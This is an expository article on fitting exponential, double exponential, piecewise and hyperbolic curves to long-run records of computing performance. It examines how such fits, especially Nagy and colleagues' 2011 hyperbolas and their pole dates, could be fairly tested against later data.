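# Whether hyperbolic fits to computing growth can be tested against later data

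## Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth, and what counts as a test

Forecasters of computing power usually fit a curve to a long record of some quantity, such as the calculations a machine can do per second, and extend it past the last data point. The most common choice is an exponential curve, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. Moore's law is the familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years.

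Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, argued that exponential growth is the wrong description. They examined records of computing speed, data storage and data transmission, most of them reaching back into the nineteenth century, and found that all of them grew faster than an exponential. They fitted hyperbolic curves, each of which reaches infinite performance at a finite date, though nobody expects that to happen. Their draft dates from April 2011, and more than fifteen years of measurements have accumulated since, so anyone can in principle compare the curves with data not used to fit them. Whether the comparison is conclusive depends on how the candidate curves differ and on what researchers agree beforehand to count as a miss.

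Three measures are common in this literature. MIPS (millions of instructions per second) counts elementary commands to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) counts only arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so there is no exact conversion between it and MIPS. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, usually adjusted for inflation.

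### Four curves and their doubling times

The curves are easiest to tell apart by doubling time, the time a quantity would take to double if it kept growing at its current rate. In the formulas below, which follow Nagy and colleagues, y is the quantity, t is the date, log is the natural logarithm, and the Greek letters are fitted constants.

Exponential growth follows log y = α + βt, which is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. The growth rate, β, and the doubling time, 0.693/β (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), are constant. Many writers use "exponential" more loosely, for anything that grows fast. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber and a co-author trace one long dispute to this looser usage. They write that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accused a critic, Ilkka Tuomi, of believing that progress in computing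 was linear, when Tuomi had only denied that it was exponential in the strict sense.

A piecewise exponential follows log y = α + βt up to a break date τ, after which the slope changes from β to β + γ. The doubling time is constant before τ and takes a different constant value afterwards. This model is hard to test because a defender can always add another break if later data depart from it. Nagy and colleagues expected it to forecast poorly because, once two trends are allowed, nothing rules out a third.

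In a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially: log y = ζ + exp(η + θt). The doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year, so it might fall from ten years to five, then to two and a half, but it never reaches zero. Kurzweil (2001) proposed this curve for computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. By his estimate, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. A few doubling times like these can show little about the shape of the curve. Read literally, they describe three exponential stretches with breaks between them. But they also fall from three years to two to one, and continuing that sequence gives zero, as a hyperbola would.

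The hyperbolic curve is y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), with λ negative. As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches an ordinary exponential, so λ measures how far the growth departs from one. The doubling time is 0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β, which falls linearly with t and so reaches zero at a finite time.

The table compares the four curves, which all start at 1 with a doubling time of ten years. The piecewise curve breaks at year 20, the double exponential's growth rate doubles every twenty years, and the hyperbola's doubling time falls by one year every five years. Each cell gives the value, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

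| Year | Exponential | Piecewise exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 1 (10) |
| 10 | 2 (10) | 2 (10) | 2.3 (7.1) | 2.2 (8) |
| 20 | 4 (10) | 4 (5) | 7.4 (5) | 5.9 (6) |
| 30 | 8 (10) | 16 (5) | 39 (3.5) | 24 (4) |
| 40 | 16 (10) | 64 (5) | 403 (2.5) | 265 (2) |
| 50 | 32 (10) | 256 (5) | 11,100 (1.8) | infinite (0) |

The hyperbola is the only one of the four curves that reaches infinity, but with these constants it stays below the double exponential for forty years and overtakes it only in the last decade, so a steep curve is not necessarily hyperbolic.

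A case with real numbers may help. The blog post *The World Population Singularity* fits estimates of world population since 10,000 BCE with the simplest kind of hyperbola, 300,000/(2100 − x), where x is the year and the result is in millions of people. The doubling time is about 8,000 years in 10,000 BCE, about 5,000 years in 5000 BCE and 1,455 years in year 0. It loses roughly seven years for every ten that pass, and runs out in 2100. (The population on this curve does not actually take 1,455 years to double from year 0. It gets there in 1,050, because the growth rate keeps rising along the way.)

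### The pole date, and the other singularity

The pole date of a fitted hyperbola is the date at which it becomes infinite, which many papers call a finite-time singularity. The doubling time is zero at that date, t = −(α + 1/λ)/β. For the hyperbola in the table, α is 0, β is 0.0693 and λ is about −0.289, which gives year 50.

The usual reason to expect growth of this kind is feedback. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review of growth models for an artificial intelligence conference, starts from the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge or technology and X′ is the speed at which it grows. If φ is exactly 1, X grows in proportion to its current level, which is exponential growth. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola fitted to the computing records solves this equation with φ = 1 − λ.

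In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give exponential growth. He then assumes that the resources people put into computing also grow exponentially, independently of this feedback, which gives double exponential growth. He shows that a stronger feedback would produce a pole, but rejects that model because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far match a double exponential.

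Sandberg identifies the weak step, which is the assumption that resources grow by themselves. If better computers make the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on computers, then resources respond to knowledge, φ rises above 1 and the pole comes back. Growth stays double exponential if the extra feedback is only logarithmic, so that X′ = (1 + log X)X, and Kurzweil uses the value of networks to argue for a term of about this kind. But if the logarithm is squared, there is a pole again. The choice between the two curves therefore depends on how strong this feedback is, which is a factual question that distaste for infinity can't settle.

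The finite-time singularity of a hyperbolic fit is different from the "technological singularity" of futurist writing. Sandberg counts nine meanings of that phrase, among them accelerating change, machines that design better machines, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Only one is a quantity going to infinity in finite time, and he notes that few people, if any, think it plausible. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts the field into three schools, none of which requires a quantity to become infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's Singularity is a period of change too fast for people to follow, and he wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite" during it. Whether a record of computing speed stays on a fitted hyperbola or falls below it is therefore no evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

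Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting one and said that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. His definition is right, but the rest goes too far. Sandberg's survey includes many models with a pole, and Paul Christiano, commenting under Felten's post, pointed out that the growth rate of the human population rose from about 0.001% a year to 1% over the long run. Still, there is no reason to think that these models hold right up to their poles.

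People who fit hyperbolas mostly accept that the curve cannot hold all the way to its pole. Nagy and colleagues say that performance cannot physically become infinite, so if the hyperbolic form is correct, the growth regime must change before the pole date. Sandberg compares the pole to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory without making it useless elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it makes the hyperbola hard to test. Later data that follow the curve would be taken as support, while any departure could be explained as the change of regime arriving a little early, so no result would count against the hyperbola.

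### What a fair test needs

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it. Papers tend to report it, often as R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, but it is weak evidence. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, describes an exercise in which random numbers from a table served as sales figures for 31 countries and as thirty candidate explanatory variables. The analyst kept the eight variables that correlated best with sales, dropped three awkward countries, and reached an adjusted R² of 0.85. A curve with three or four constants is less likely to fit well by chance than a model chosen from thirty variables, but Nagy and colleagues call their own in-sample fits an unreliable guide to the future.

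An out-of-sample test compares the curve with data not used to fit it. The best way to do this is to publish a forecast and wait for new data, but it is also the slowest. As Armstrong concedes, forecasters may not be able to wait that long, so they often use a hindcast instead. They cut a historical series off at some past date, say 1980, fit the curve to the earlier data, and score it on the later data. A hindcast gives an immediate answer and can be repeated with many cut-off dates. Its drawback is that the analyst already knows what happened after the cut-off. Someone who tries a hyperbola because the whole record visibly speeds up has used the later years to choose the curve, even if those years were left out of the fit.

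A fair test of a hyperbola against later data needs a curve published with its constants, later measurements of the same quantity made in the same way, enough years in between, and a condition for failure set in advance.

A claim about growth can be tested against later data only if it specifies the curve's constants. "Computing speed grows hyperbolically" fits many different curves, and whichever one happens to pass near the new points will look like a success. Kurzweil's prediction can be tested because he used his fitted formula to calculate that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which a reader can compare with actual prices.

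Measuring the same quantity in earlier and later data is hard because hardware designs keep changing. Processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, as Rieber notes, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing because manufacturers began putting several processor cores on one chip. Whether an analyst reported a break in the trend would therefore depend on which measure they had chosen. The selection of machines matters too. The computing data fitted in 2011 are record series, which include only machines that beat every earlier machine. If ordinary laptops were added to such a series, growth would seem to slow only because the standard for inclusion had dropped.

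Curves that agree on past data take time to separate, and in the first years after a fit the scatter in the data can easily be larger than the gap between them. Collecting data for longer can still help. Rik Blok wrote up the prices and performance of computer components between 1993 and 2011, then kept adding data to the same page, *Trends in Computing (2011)*, until 2021, by which point the trends showed what he calls a dramatic slowdown. A curve can also fail before its pole date. The hyperbola for world population has its pole in 2100, but it was fitted to data ending in 1950, and growth since then has been roughly linear, so it has already failed.

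People most often leave out the condition for failure, which prevents a change of regime from being used as an excuse. The condition could be that the curve is wrong if the measured value in 2025 is less than a tenth of the value on the curve, whatever the explanation. Armstrong wants such criteria written down before the forecast, because people tend to reinterpret disappointing evidence or change the criteria until the forecast passes. He also wants every method compared with reasonable alternatives on equal terms. One study he criticises used 28 observations for its favoured model and two for the competitor. For a hyperbola, the obvious alternatives are the exponential, the double exponential and the piecewise exponential, all fitted to the same points.

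Nagy and colleagues compared those four. They also looked forward to comparing them again as more data came in, but they did not say how much worse than the others a curve would have to fit before they dropped it. Anyone who runs the test today has to choose that rule with the later data already available. The fair substitute is a rule that somebody could have written in 2011, which is to keep every curve as it was fitted then and see which lies closest to the later measurements on a logarithmic scale.

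## The historical records of computing and the curves fitted to them

Comparing the 2011 curves with later measurements requires knowing which machines went into them. Nagy and colleagues did not collect their own data. They used a set they considered unrivalled in scope and reliability, which Koh and Magee had published in 2006 in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*.

### Koh and Magee's six records

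The data cover storing information, moving it, and computing with it. Koh and Magee measured each in physical terms and again per dollar, which gives six series.

| Job | Physical measure | Cost measure | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | information per unit of volume | information per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | kilobits per second | kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
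| Computation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Dollar figures are in 2004 dollars, and five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They can go back that far because the measures do not depend on how a device works. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Magee (2008) called them functional performance metrics and defined them as a system's output divided by some input, such as bits per second per dollar. Information stored per unit volume, unlike transistor count, can be measured for both punch cards and optical disks.

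Koh and Magee kept only the record-breaking points, and Nagy and colleagues did the same, because the history has many gaps and a researcher who wants only the best machine of each period does not have to track down all the others. But a record series can never fall, and it has no entries for years in which nothing improved. It also combines machines of very different sizes in one series. The latest machines in the computing series range from personal computers to supercomputers, so the record for raw speed can rise just because a laboratory paid for a bigger machine. This affects the series for speed per dollar less. Anyone extending the raw-speed series to the present would have to decide whether a building full of processors counts as one computer.

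Nagy and colleagues published their curves in 2011 but fitted them to data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, so the data cannot run past that year. A test in 2026 can therefore use about twenty years of later data, rather than only the fifteen since the curves were published. The first five of those years provide a slightly weaker test, because Nagy and colleagues had already lived through them when they chose which curves to try.

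Magee himself read such records as exponential. In the 2008 talk he reported more than forty long-term cases, from batteries to computing, with rates of progress between about 1% and 45% a year, and he described the general pattern as "noisy" exponentials. He attributed this to the accumulation of engineering knowledge, assuming that a technology improves at a rate proportional to the capability it already has, which leads directly to an exponential. He also considered the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. Fitted to Moore's original data, it gave a ceiling below 10^4, but the real figure was about 10^9 by the time of the talk, which is a good reason to reject it. Neither this result nor the other alternative in his talk, a power law in cumulative production, bears on curves that grow faster than an exponential.

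Magee also argued that Moore had been lucky, because computing had already improved by seven powers of ten before 1965 and Moore's rate matched that of the previous fifty years. But the same total could result from steady progress or from progress that came mostly at the end of the period. Other records of the same history suggest that much of it came late.

### Other records of the same history

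*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) traces computing performance back to arithmetic done by hand. It includes all 253 devices for which Nordhaus could find basic data on price and performance, so the data are not a series of record-setting machines. One unit on his scale is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and to multiply two in eighty. Compared with manual arithmetic, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), put the gain in the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten, a doubling time of about thirty years.

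The break in the trend comes at almost the same time as a change in how Nordhaus measured performance. Until the war nearly all commercial machines could only add, so he rated them by how fast they added. For machines from about 1944 onwards he used other measures, including a formula by Kenneth Knight that also takes account of memory and word size, and for recent decades he used benchmark programs. He then linked these measures into one index. The break need not be an artefact, since electronic computers arrived in those years, but its size depends on how many additions are counted as equal to one unit of Knight's formula. Nordhaus also acknowledges that the index leaves out software, networks and the other things that make a fast processor useful.

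Gray (1999), a Microsoft researcher, gives a simpler account in the Turing Award lecture *What Next?*. Gray defined performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, and divided it by the price of the system for three years. He saw three growth curves, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that, when designers could put very large numbers of transistors on one chip. The yearly doubling may overstate how fast hardware improved. Later in the lecture, Gray points back to the same chart and describes a yearly doubling since 1985 as the combined result of hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. At 60% a year, hardware alone would double about every eighteen months.

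Gray and Nordhaus disagree about how quickly mechanical calculators improved. Gray's doubling every seven years from 1890 gives a gain of about 140 times by 1940, whereas Nordhaus's working version has a gain of perhaps ten times over a full century. Few people cared about these machines at the time (Nordhaus counts only about 1,500 made worldwide by 1890), and comparative tests of them are rare. Yet the early decades strongly influence any curve fitted to the whole record. The more slowly the calculators improved, the more dramatic the later acceleration looks.

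Gray's three numbers also show how unstable a pole date can be. If we assign each doubling time to the middle of its period, we get seven years in 1925, 2.3 years in 1970 and one year in 1992. A straight line through the first two values reaches zero in 1992, while a line through the last two reaches zero in 2009. This calculation is too crude to use as a forecast, but in it one more period of data moves the hyperbola's pole by almost two decades.

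*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much all the world's devices together could store, transmit and compute between 1986 and 2007, across sixty technologies including paper and vinyl records. General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. The computing and storage figures measure the installed stock, which grows when people buy more copies of the same laptop, even if the best laptop is no better than before. These totals therefore can't be used to extend Koh and Magee's series.

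They are still instructive because the growth of total computing capacity speeds up. The revised account in Hilbert and López (2012), *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, also includes special-purpose chips, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside cars and microwave ovens. The combined capacity went from 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. The doubling time was about 17 months in the first interval, 13 in the second and 12 in the third. Part of this acceleration comes from adding together two categories that grew at different rates. Over the whole period, the capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 61% a year and that of special-purpose chips by 86%, and the general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% to 3%. When two exponentials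 with different rates are added, the growth rate of the sum climbs towards the faster rate, so the total can grow superexponentially even if neither component does.

### From a straight line to a hyperbola

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each of their six series:

log y = α + βt + ε

The last term, ε, is the error, the vertical distance between a data point and the line. This kind of regression assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent of each other, have the same spread throughout, and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors from the straight-line fits and concluded that the trend was not straight and the errors were not independent, so they replaced those two assumptions and kept the other two.

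To let the trend bend, they used a family of transformations that the statisticians Box and Cox had introduced in 1964. It transforms y into (y^λ − 1)/λ, where λ is a shape parameter, and as λ approaches zero the result approaches log y. Statisticians usually look for the λ that makes the transformed data fit a straight line and then do everything else on the transformed scale. Nagy and colleagues instead solved for y, which gives the curve from the previous section, and fitted this directly:

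log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε

The family includes the exponential (λ = 0), hyperbolic curves (λ below zero) and curves that grow more slowly than an exponential (λ above zero). If λ is 1, y is a straight line in time. If λ is −1, y = 1/(1 − α − βt), the simplest hyperbola, and if λ is −0.5, y is the square of such a hyperbola. Testing whether growth is exponential therefore means testing whether λ differs from zero.

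The replacement for independence matters just as much. Suppose one machine lies well above the trend. A record series contains only machines that beat it, so the next few points will probably lie above the trend too. An analyst who treats these points as independent will count roughly the same piece of evidence several times and get error margins that are too narrow. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed errors at dates t and t′ to be correlated, with a covariance of

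σ² exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

where σ² is the variance and ρ sets how quickly the correlation dies away. If ρ were five years, errors a year apart would have a correlation of 0.82, errors five years apart 0.37, and errors twenty years apart almost none. They tried three other forms of correlation and kept this one because it fitted best. They then estimated all the constants separately for each of the six series.

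In all six, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, which is the paper's firmest result. Within this family of curves, and after allowing for correlated errors, a constant doubling time does not fit the long records.

Nagy and colleagues calculated a pole date for each series, with an approximate standard error, and concluded that the uncertainties were much too large for any meaningful timing, though more data might change that.

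The same fit can rule out an exponential and still leave the pole date vague, because the pole recedes towards infinity as λ approaches zero. The doubling time falls by 0.693 × |λ| years per year, so the time left until the pole is the current doubling time divided by that number. With a current doubling time of ten years, the pole is 48 years away if λ = −0.3, 72 years away if λ = −0.2 and 144 years away if λ = −0.1. An estimate that placed λ anywhere between −0.3 and −0.1 would comfortably exclude zero but leave a range of about a century for the pole date.

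Rejecting λ = 0 in favour of a negative λ also does not establish that there is a pole, because every curve in the power family that bends upwards has one. The regression could only distinguish between an exponential, something slower, and a hyperbola. The appendix of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which lists the growth that follows from different equations, includes curves outside this family. Some accelerate for ever without a pole, and one has a pole at date t* but grows as exp(1/(t* − t)) rather than as a hyperbola. If the true curve were one of these, the regression would still return a negative λ and a pole date.

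### The piecewise and double exponential, and the BIC

Nagy and colleagues knew this, and fitted two alternative curves to the same points, treating errors in the same way. One was the double exponential that Kurzweil had proposed. The other was an exponential with a single break. That idea already had some support from Nordhaus's wartime break and from a study by Amaya and Magee that described the history of wireless transmission in terms of abrupt shifts.

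Breaks are risky because an analyst can put them wherever they suit a story. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned the group that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The group therefore required the two stretches to meet at the break and chose the date that made the observations most probable. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat their break dates as technological revolutions.

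This model also fitted all six series better than the plain exponential. In each series, the improvement from its two extra constants, the break date and the change of slope, was statistically significant in a likelihood ratio test. The evidence of acceleration in these records therefore supports both a hyperbola and one constant doubling time followed by another over a single constant doubling time.

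Nagy and colleagues then had to compare models of different complexity. A model with more adjustable constants will generally fit more closely, whether or not it is right, so they used a score that charges for each constant, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the model. A lower score is better. With fifty data points, log n is 3.9, so each additional constant must raise log L by almost 2 to improve the score. They also tried the older Akaike criterion (AIC), which adds 2 points per constant regardless of n, and got similar results. They preferred BIC for its larger penalty.

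All four models include two constants for the errors, σ² and ρ. With the trend constants included, the exponential has four constants, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the piecewise exponential has six. The scores are as follows.

| Comparison | Result across the six series |
|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential against hyperbola | piecewise better in five, hyperbola better for bandwidth in kilobits per second |
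| Double exponential against hyperbola | hyperbola better in four, double exponential in two |

The piecewise model did well despite being penalized for having one more constant than the hyperbola. The hyperbola and the double exponential both have five constants, so the penalty cancels and the score between them depends only on which curve fits the points more closely. Four wins out of six is weak evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in six about a third of the time, and the six comparisons are not independent, since speed and speed per dollar describe overlapping sets of machines.

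A count of wins also ignores how large each win was. As a rule of thumb, a BIC gap of 2 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 between two models that seemed equally likely beforehand. Nagy and colleagues judged the gaps between the three superexponential models much too small to rank them, and called the results inconclusive about which form was best. They placed the double exponential third "in a very close race" but added that it might still predict best.

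Three of the four made a stronger claim in *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), an extended abstract posted that March. They argued that people should take hyperbolic growth with a pole seriously, as the sign of a coming change of regime. In support, they reported that the hyperbola fits the data better than Kurzweil's double exponential "more often than not", which is accurate, since it did so in four cases out of six. But they do not mention the piecewise exponential, which has no pole and fit better than the hyperbola in five cases out of six. Someone who read only the abstract would think the hyperbola had fit best.

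The piecewise model is more plausible than Nagy and colleagues allowed. A record series follows the best technology available at each date. Suppose mechanical calculators improve exponentially at one rate and electronic computers at a faster one. The record follows the calculators until the computers overtake them, then follows the computers, so it is a piecewise exponential with a steeper second piece. After enough replacements by faster-improving technologies, the record would look smooth and accelerating, even though each technology improved at a constant rate. On this account, the acceleration lasts only as long as faster-improving technologies keep arriving, and the fitted curve does not show when the next one will arrive.

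BIC does not solve the problem of prediction either, and Nagy and colleagues' warning about in-sample fits also applies to penalised scores. The penalty guards only against adding constants to get a closer fit. It does not help when curves with the same number of constants nearly coincide over the data and then diverge.

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to seven yearly totals of the world's digital data, from 2006 to 2012. The exponential had a correlation of 0.9997 with the data and the logistic had 0.9999. Makarenko preferred the logistic, partly because unlimited growth is physically impossible, and predicted that data production would level off at 13.2 zettabytes (13.2 × 10^21 bytes) a year. Although both curves fit the data closely, they differ by a factor of about five for 2020, eight years after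 the last data point. The exponential gives roughly 64 zettabytes and the logistic gives 12. The total for 2012 must also have been a projection, since the paper was written in 2011, so the curves were partly fitted to an earlier forecast.

### A possible derivation of the hyperbola

A fitted curve deserves more trust when there is a reason to expect its shape. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues offer a possible reason for the power family. Unlike the feedback argument in the previous section, their explanation starts from probability and does not depend on better computers helping people to build better computers.

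The derivation uses unit cost, c, which is the inverse of performance, so if performance is in megabits per dollar, c is in dollars per megabit. Nagy and colleagues treat the date of an innovation as random, and F(t) is the probability that the innovation has happened by date t. Cost depends on time only through F(t). They then assume that cost falls as F(t) rises, that it is never negative, and that the costs of independent technologies add up.

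The last condition largely determines the function, because probabilities of independent events multiply while costs are supposed to add, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If one technology has a probability of 1/2 of having arrived, its cost is log 2, or 0.69. Two such technologies have a joint probability of 1/4 and a joint cost of log 4, or 1.39, which is twice as much. When Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, he proved that only the logarithm satisfies these conditions, up to a constant factor. The cost is therefore c = −log F(t). An innovation that arrives surprisingly early, when F is still small, has a high cost, and the cost approaches zero as F approaches 1.

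The remaining step is to find F. Suppose an innovation needs many separate parts, all of them essential. It is complete only when the slowest part is, so its date is the maximum of many random dates. For maxima there is a general result, similar to the one that makes averages follow a bell curve. If the parts are numerous and sufficiently independent, the maximum in most cases approximately follows a generalised extreme value distribution:

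F(t) = exp{−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ)}

Performance is 1/c, or −1/log F(t). Substituting this F gives (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), the same curve that the regression used. The shape parameter λ determines which of the three types of extreme value distribution F is. The Fréchet type has λ above zero and gives growth slower than an exponential, the Gumbel type has λ = 0 and gives exponential growth, and the reversed Weibull type has λ below zero and gives a hyperbola.

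The argument is elegant, but its assumptions are strong. The parts of a computing technology are hardly independent, since an advance in etching silicon speeds up processors, memory and network equipment at once. It is also not obvious that the cost of a megabit should measure how surprising an invention's date was. Nagy and colleagues present the argument only as a possible explanation.

Even granting all of this, the derivation yields the whole family and gives no reason to expect a negative λ. The reversed Weibull distribution applies when there is a latest possible date by which every part is certain to be finished. At that date, F equals 1, cost is zero and performance is infinite. This date is the pole of the hyperbola, and the argument gives no reason why computing should have one. If parts could take indefinitely long to finish, the same reasoning leads to exponential growth or something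 slower. The choice between these cases comes from the fitted λ, and so from the same historical data as before.

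## Why different curves agree on the past, and when they separate

In Nagy and colleagues' charts, the four fitted curves lie close together over the years with data, and then "the extrapolations diverge wildly". Both facts follow from how a hyperbola's growth rate changes as it nears its pole. The same algebra shows how long it takes before later data can favour one curve.

### How a hyperbola pulls away

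Let T be the pole date. In the 2011 formula, the expression 1 + λ(α + βt) is a straight line in t that reaches zero at T, so it equals a constant times (T − t). The hyperbola is therefore

y = C(T − t)^(−1/|λ|)

where C is a constant and |λ| is λ without its minus sign. The logarithm of y is log C − (1/|λ|) log(T − t), and the slope of this logarithm is the growth rate:

growth rate = 1/(|λ|(T − t))

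Dividing 0.693 by the growth rate gives the doubling time:

doubling time = 0.693 × |λ| × (T − t)

The growth rate of a hyperbolic curve equals a constant divided by the years left to the pole, so it doubles each time those years halve. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used this relation for world population.

Suppose |λ| is 0.1 and the pole is 30 years away. The growth rate is 1/(0.1 × 30), or one third per year, and the doubling time is 2.1 years, close to the two years of Moore's revised law. After t years the hyperbola has grown by a factor of (30/(30 − t))^10, and an exponential with the same starting rate has grown by a factor of e^(t/3). The table adds a double exponential that starts with the same growth rate and acceleration as the hyperbola.

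| Years from start | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola ÷ exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 28 | 52 | 58 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 786 | 13,060 | 59,049 | 75 |
| 25 | 4,160 | 447,000 | 60 million | 14,500 |

The hyperbola takes ten years to get a factor of two ahead of the exponential. Ten years after that, it is ahead by a factor of 75. The gap opens slowly because the two curves start with the same slope and differ at first only through the bend of the hyperbola, so the logarithm of their ratio initially grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed. A more distant pole delays the separation. If the pole were 60 years away and the starting rate were the same (so that |λ| was 0.05), the hyperbola would take about fifteen years to get a factor of two ahead. Whether a factor of two is enough to tell the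 curves apart depends on how large the errors of real technology forecasts are.

The double exponential is much harder to distinguish from the hyperbola. After ten years it is only 10% lower, and the two differ by a factor of two only after nearly seventeen years, when the hyperbola is more than halfway to its pole.

Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, in *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, ran into the same problem with prices. Earlier researchers had fitted double exponentials to runaway inflation in seven countries, including Germany in 1920–23 and Hungary in 1945–46. Sornette and his colleagues fitted curves with a pole to the same episodes. In their model, rapid price rises make people expect still faster ones and set their own prices accordingly. The curve has a pole if people adjust continuously, but not if they adjust in steps, because the doubling time cannot shrink below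 the length of a step. Growth then keeps getting steeper without a final date. They conclude that the two descriptions are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the pole is about as long as one step. Computer hardware also advances in steps, as product generations, so on this reasoning the difference might become visible only in the last few years before the pole.

A third way to choose the rival curve is to fit an exponential to the whole record, but this makes the test look far easier than it is. The fitted exponential has the record's average growth rate, which is lower than the hyperbola's latest rate, which the table uses. If the example is extended 30 years into the past, the hyperbola rises 1,024-fold over those years. On a logarithmic chart, the exponential is a straight line that can stay within 35% of the hyperbola throughout, so both would have a high R². But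 the exponential grows at only 0.23 per year, compared with one third for the hyperbola at the end of the record. Ten years after the record ends, the exponential is below the hyperbola by a factor of nearly eight.

If a hyperbola predicts later data better than this line does, that shows only that growth had already sped up before the fit, which was already visible in the fitted data. Comparing the hyperbola with models that follow the recent growth rate is more informative. One such model is the piecewise exponential, whose second piece covers the later part of the record. It also did best in the 2011 comparison.

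### Why the pole date is so hard to estimate

Data near the end of a record fix the current growth rate quite well, but the same rate fits either a near pole with a large |λ| or a distant pole with a small one. Only the bend in the older data can separate the two, and it may be slight. The next table covers several hyperbolas, each over a 30-year record that ends with a growth rate of one third per year, and shows how close a straight line can stay to each curve over the whole record.

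| Years from end of record to pole | \|λ\| | Largest gap from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 23% |
| 120 | 0.025 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 6% |

If individual machines scatter around the trend by a factor of two, bends of 6% and 13% are very hard to distinguish, even though their poles are 180 years apart. As the pole moves further away, the curve approaches an exponential and the likelihood levels off instead of falling. The data may therefore rule out a pole next year but not one in a thousand years. This makes the margin of error lopsided, with a fairly firm early limit and a very loose late one. The approximate standard errors in years that Nagy and colleagues list beside their pole dates do not show this asymmetry. In the worst case, the best fit has its pole at infinity, and the reported date is the latest one the analyst allowed the computer to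 try. This happens in the joint fit to five AI metrics in the blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, met this difficulty when they fitted world population from year 0 to 1998. They call a direct fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of constants fit almost equally well, with typical errors that differ by a few per cent at most. They therefore fixed the pole at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and estimated only the exponent, which is 1/|λ| in the notation used here. The exponents came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Dividing each exponent by the years left gives the growth rate on each curve, and for 1970 the three rates are 1.47%, 1.44% and 1.43%. The curves have poles twenty years apart and agree on the growth rate to within a twentieth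 of a percentage point. (None of them is close to the actual rate, which peaked that year at 2.1%.)

When Johansen and Sornette also let the pole vary freely, the fit put it at 2078, with an exponent of 1.9. They then added oscillations around the trend, hoping to determine the date more precisely, and estimated 2052 plus or minus ten years, a range that excludes the earlier estimate of 2078.

The date also depends on where the data end. Other researchers have fitted the same quantity with different last years.

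| Fit to world population | Last data | Exponent (1/\|λ\|) | Pole date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 0.99 | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, pole free | 1998 | 1.9 | 2078 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2020 | 1 (assumed) | 2084 ± 0.6 |
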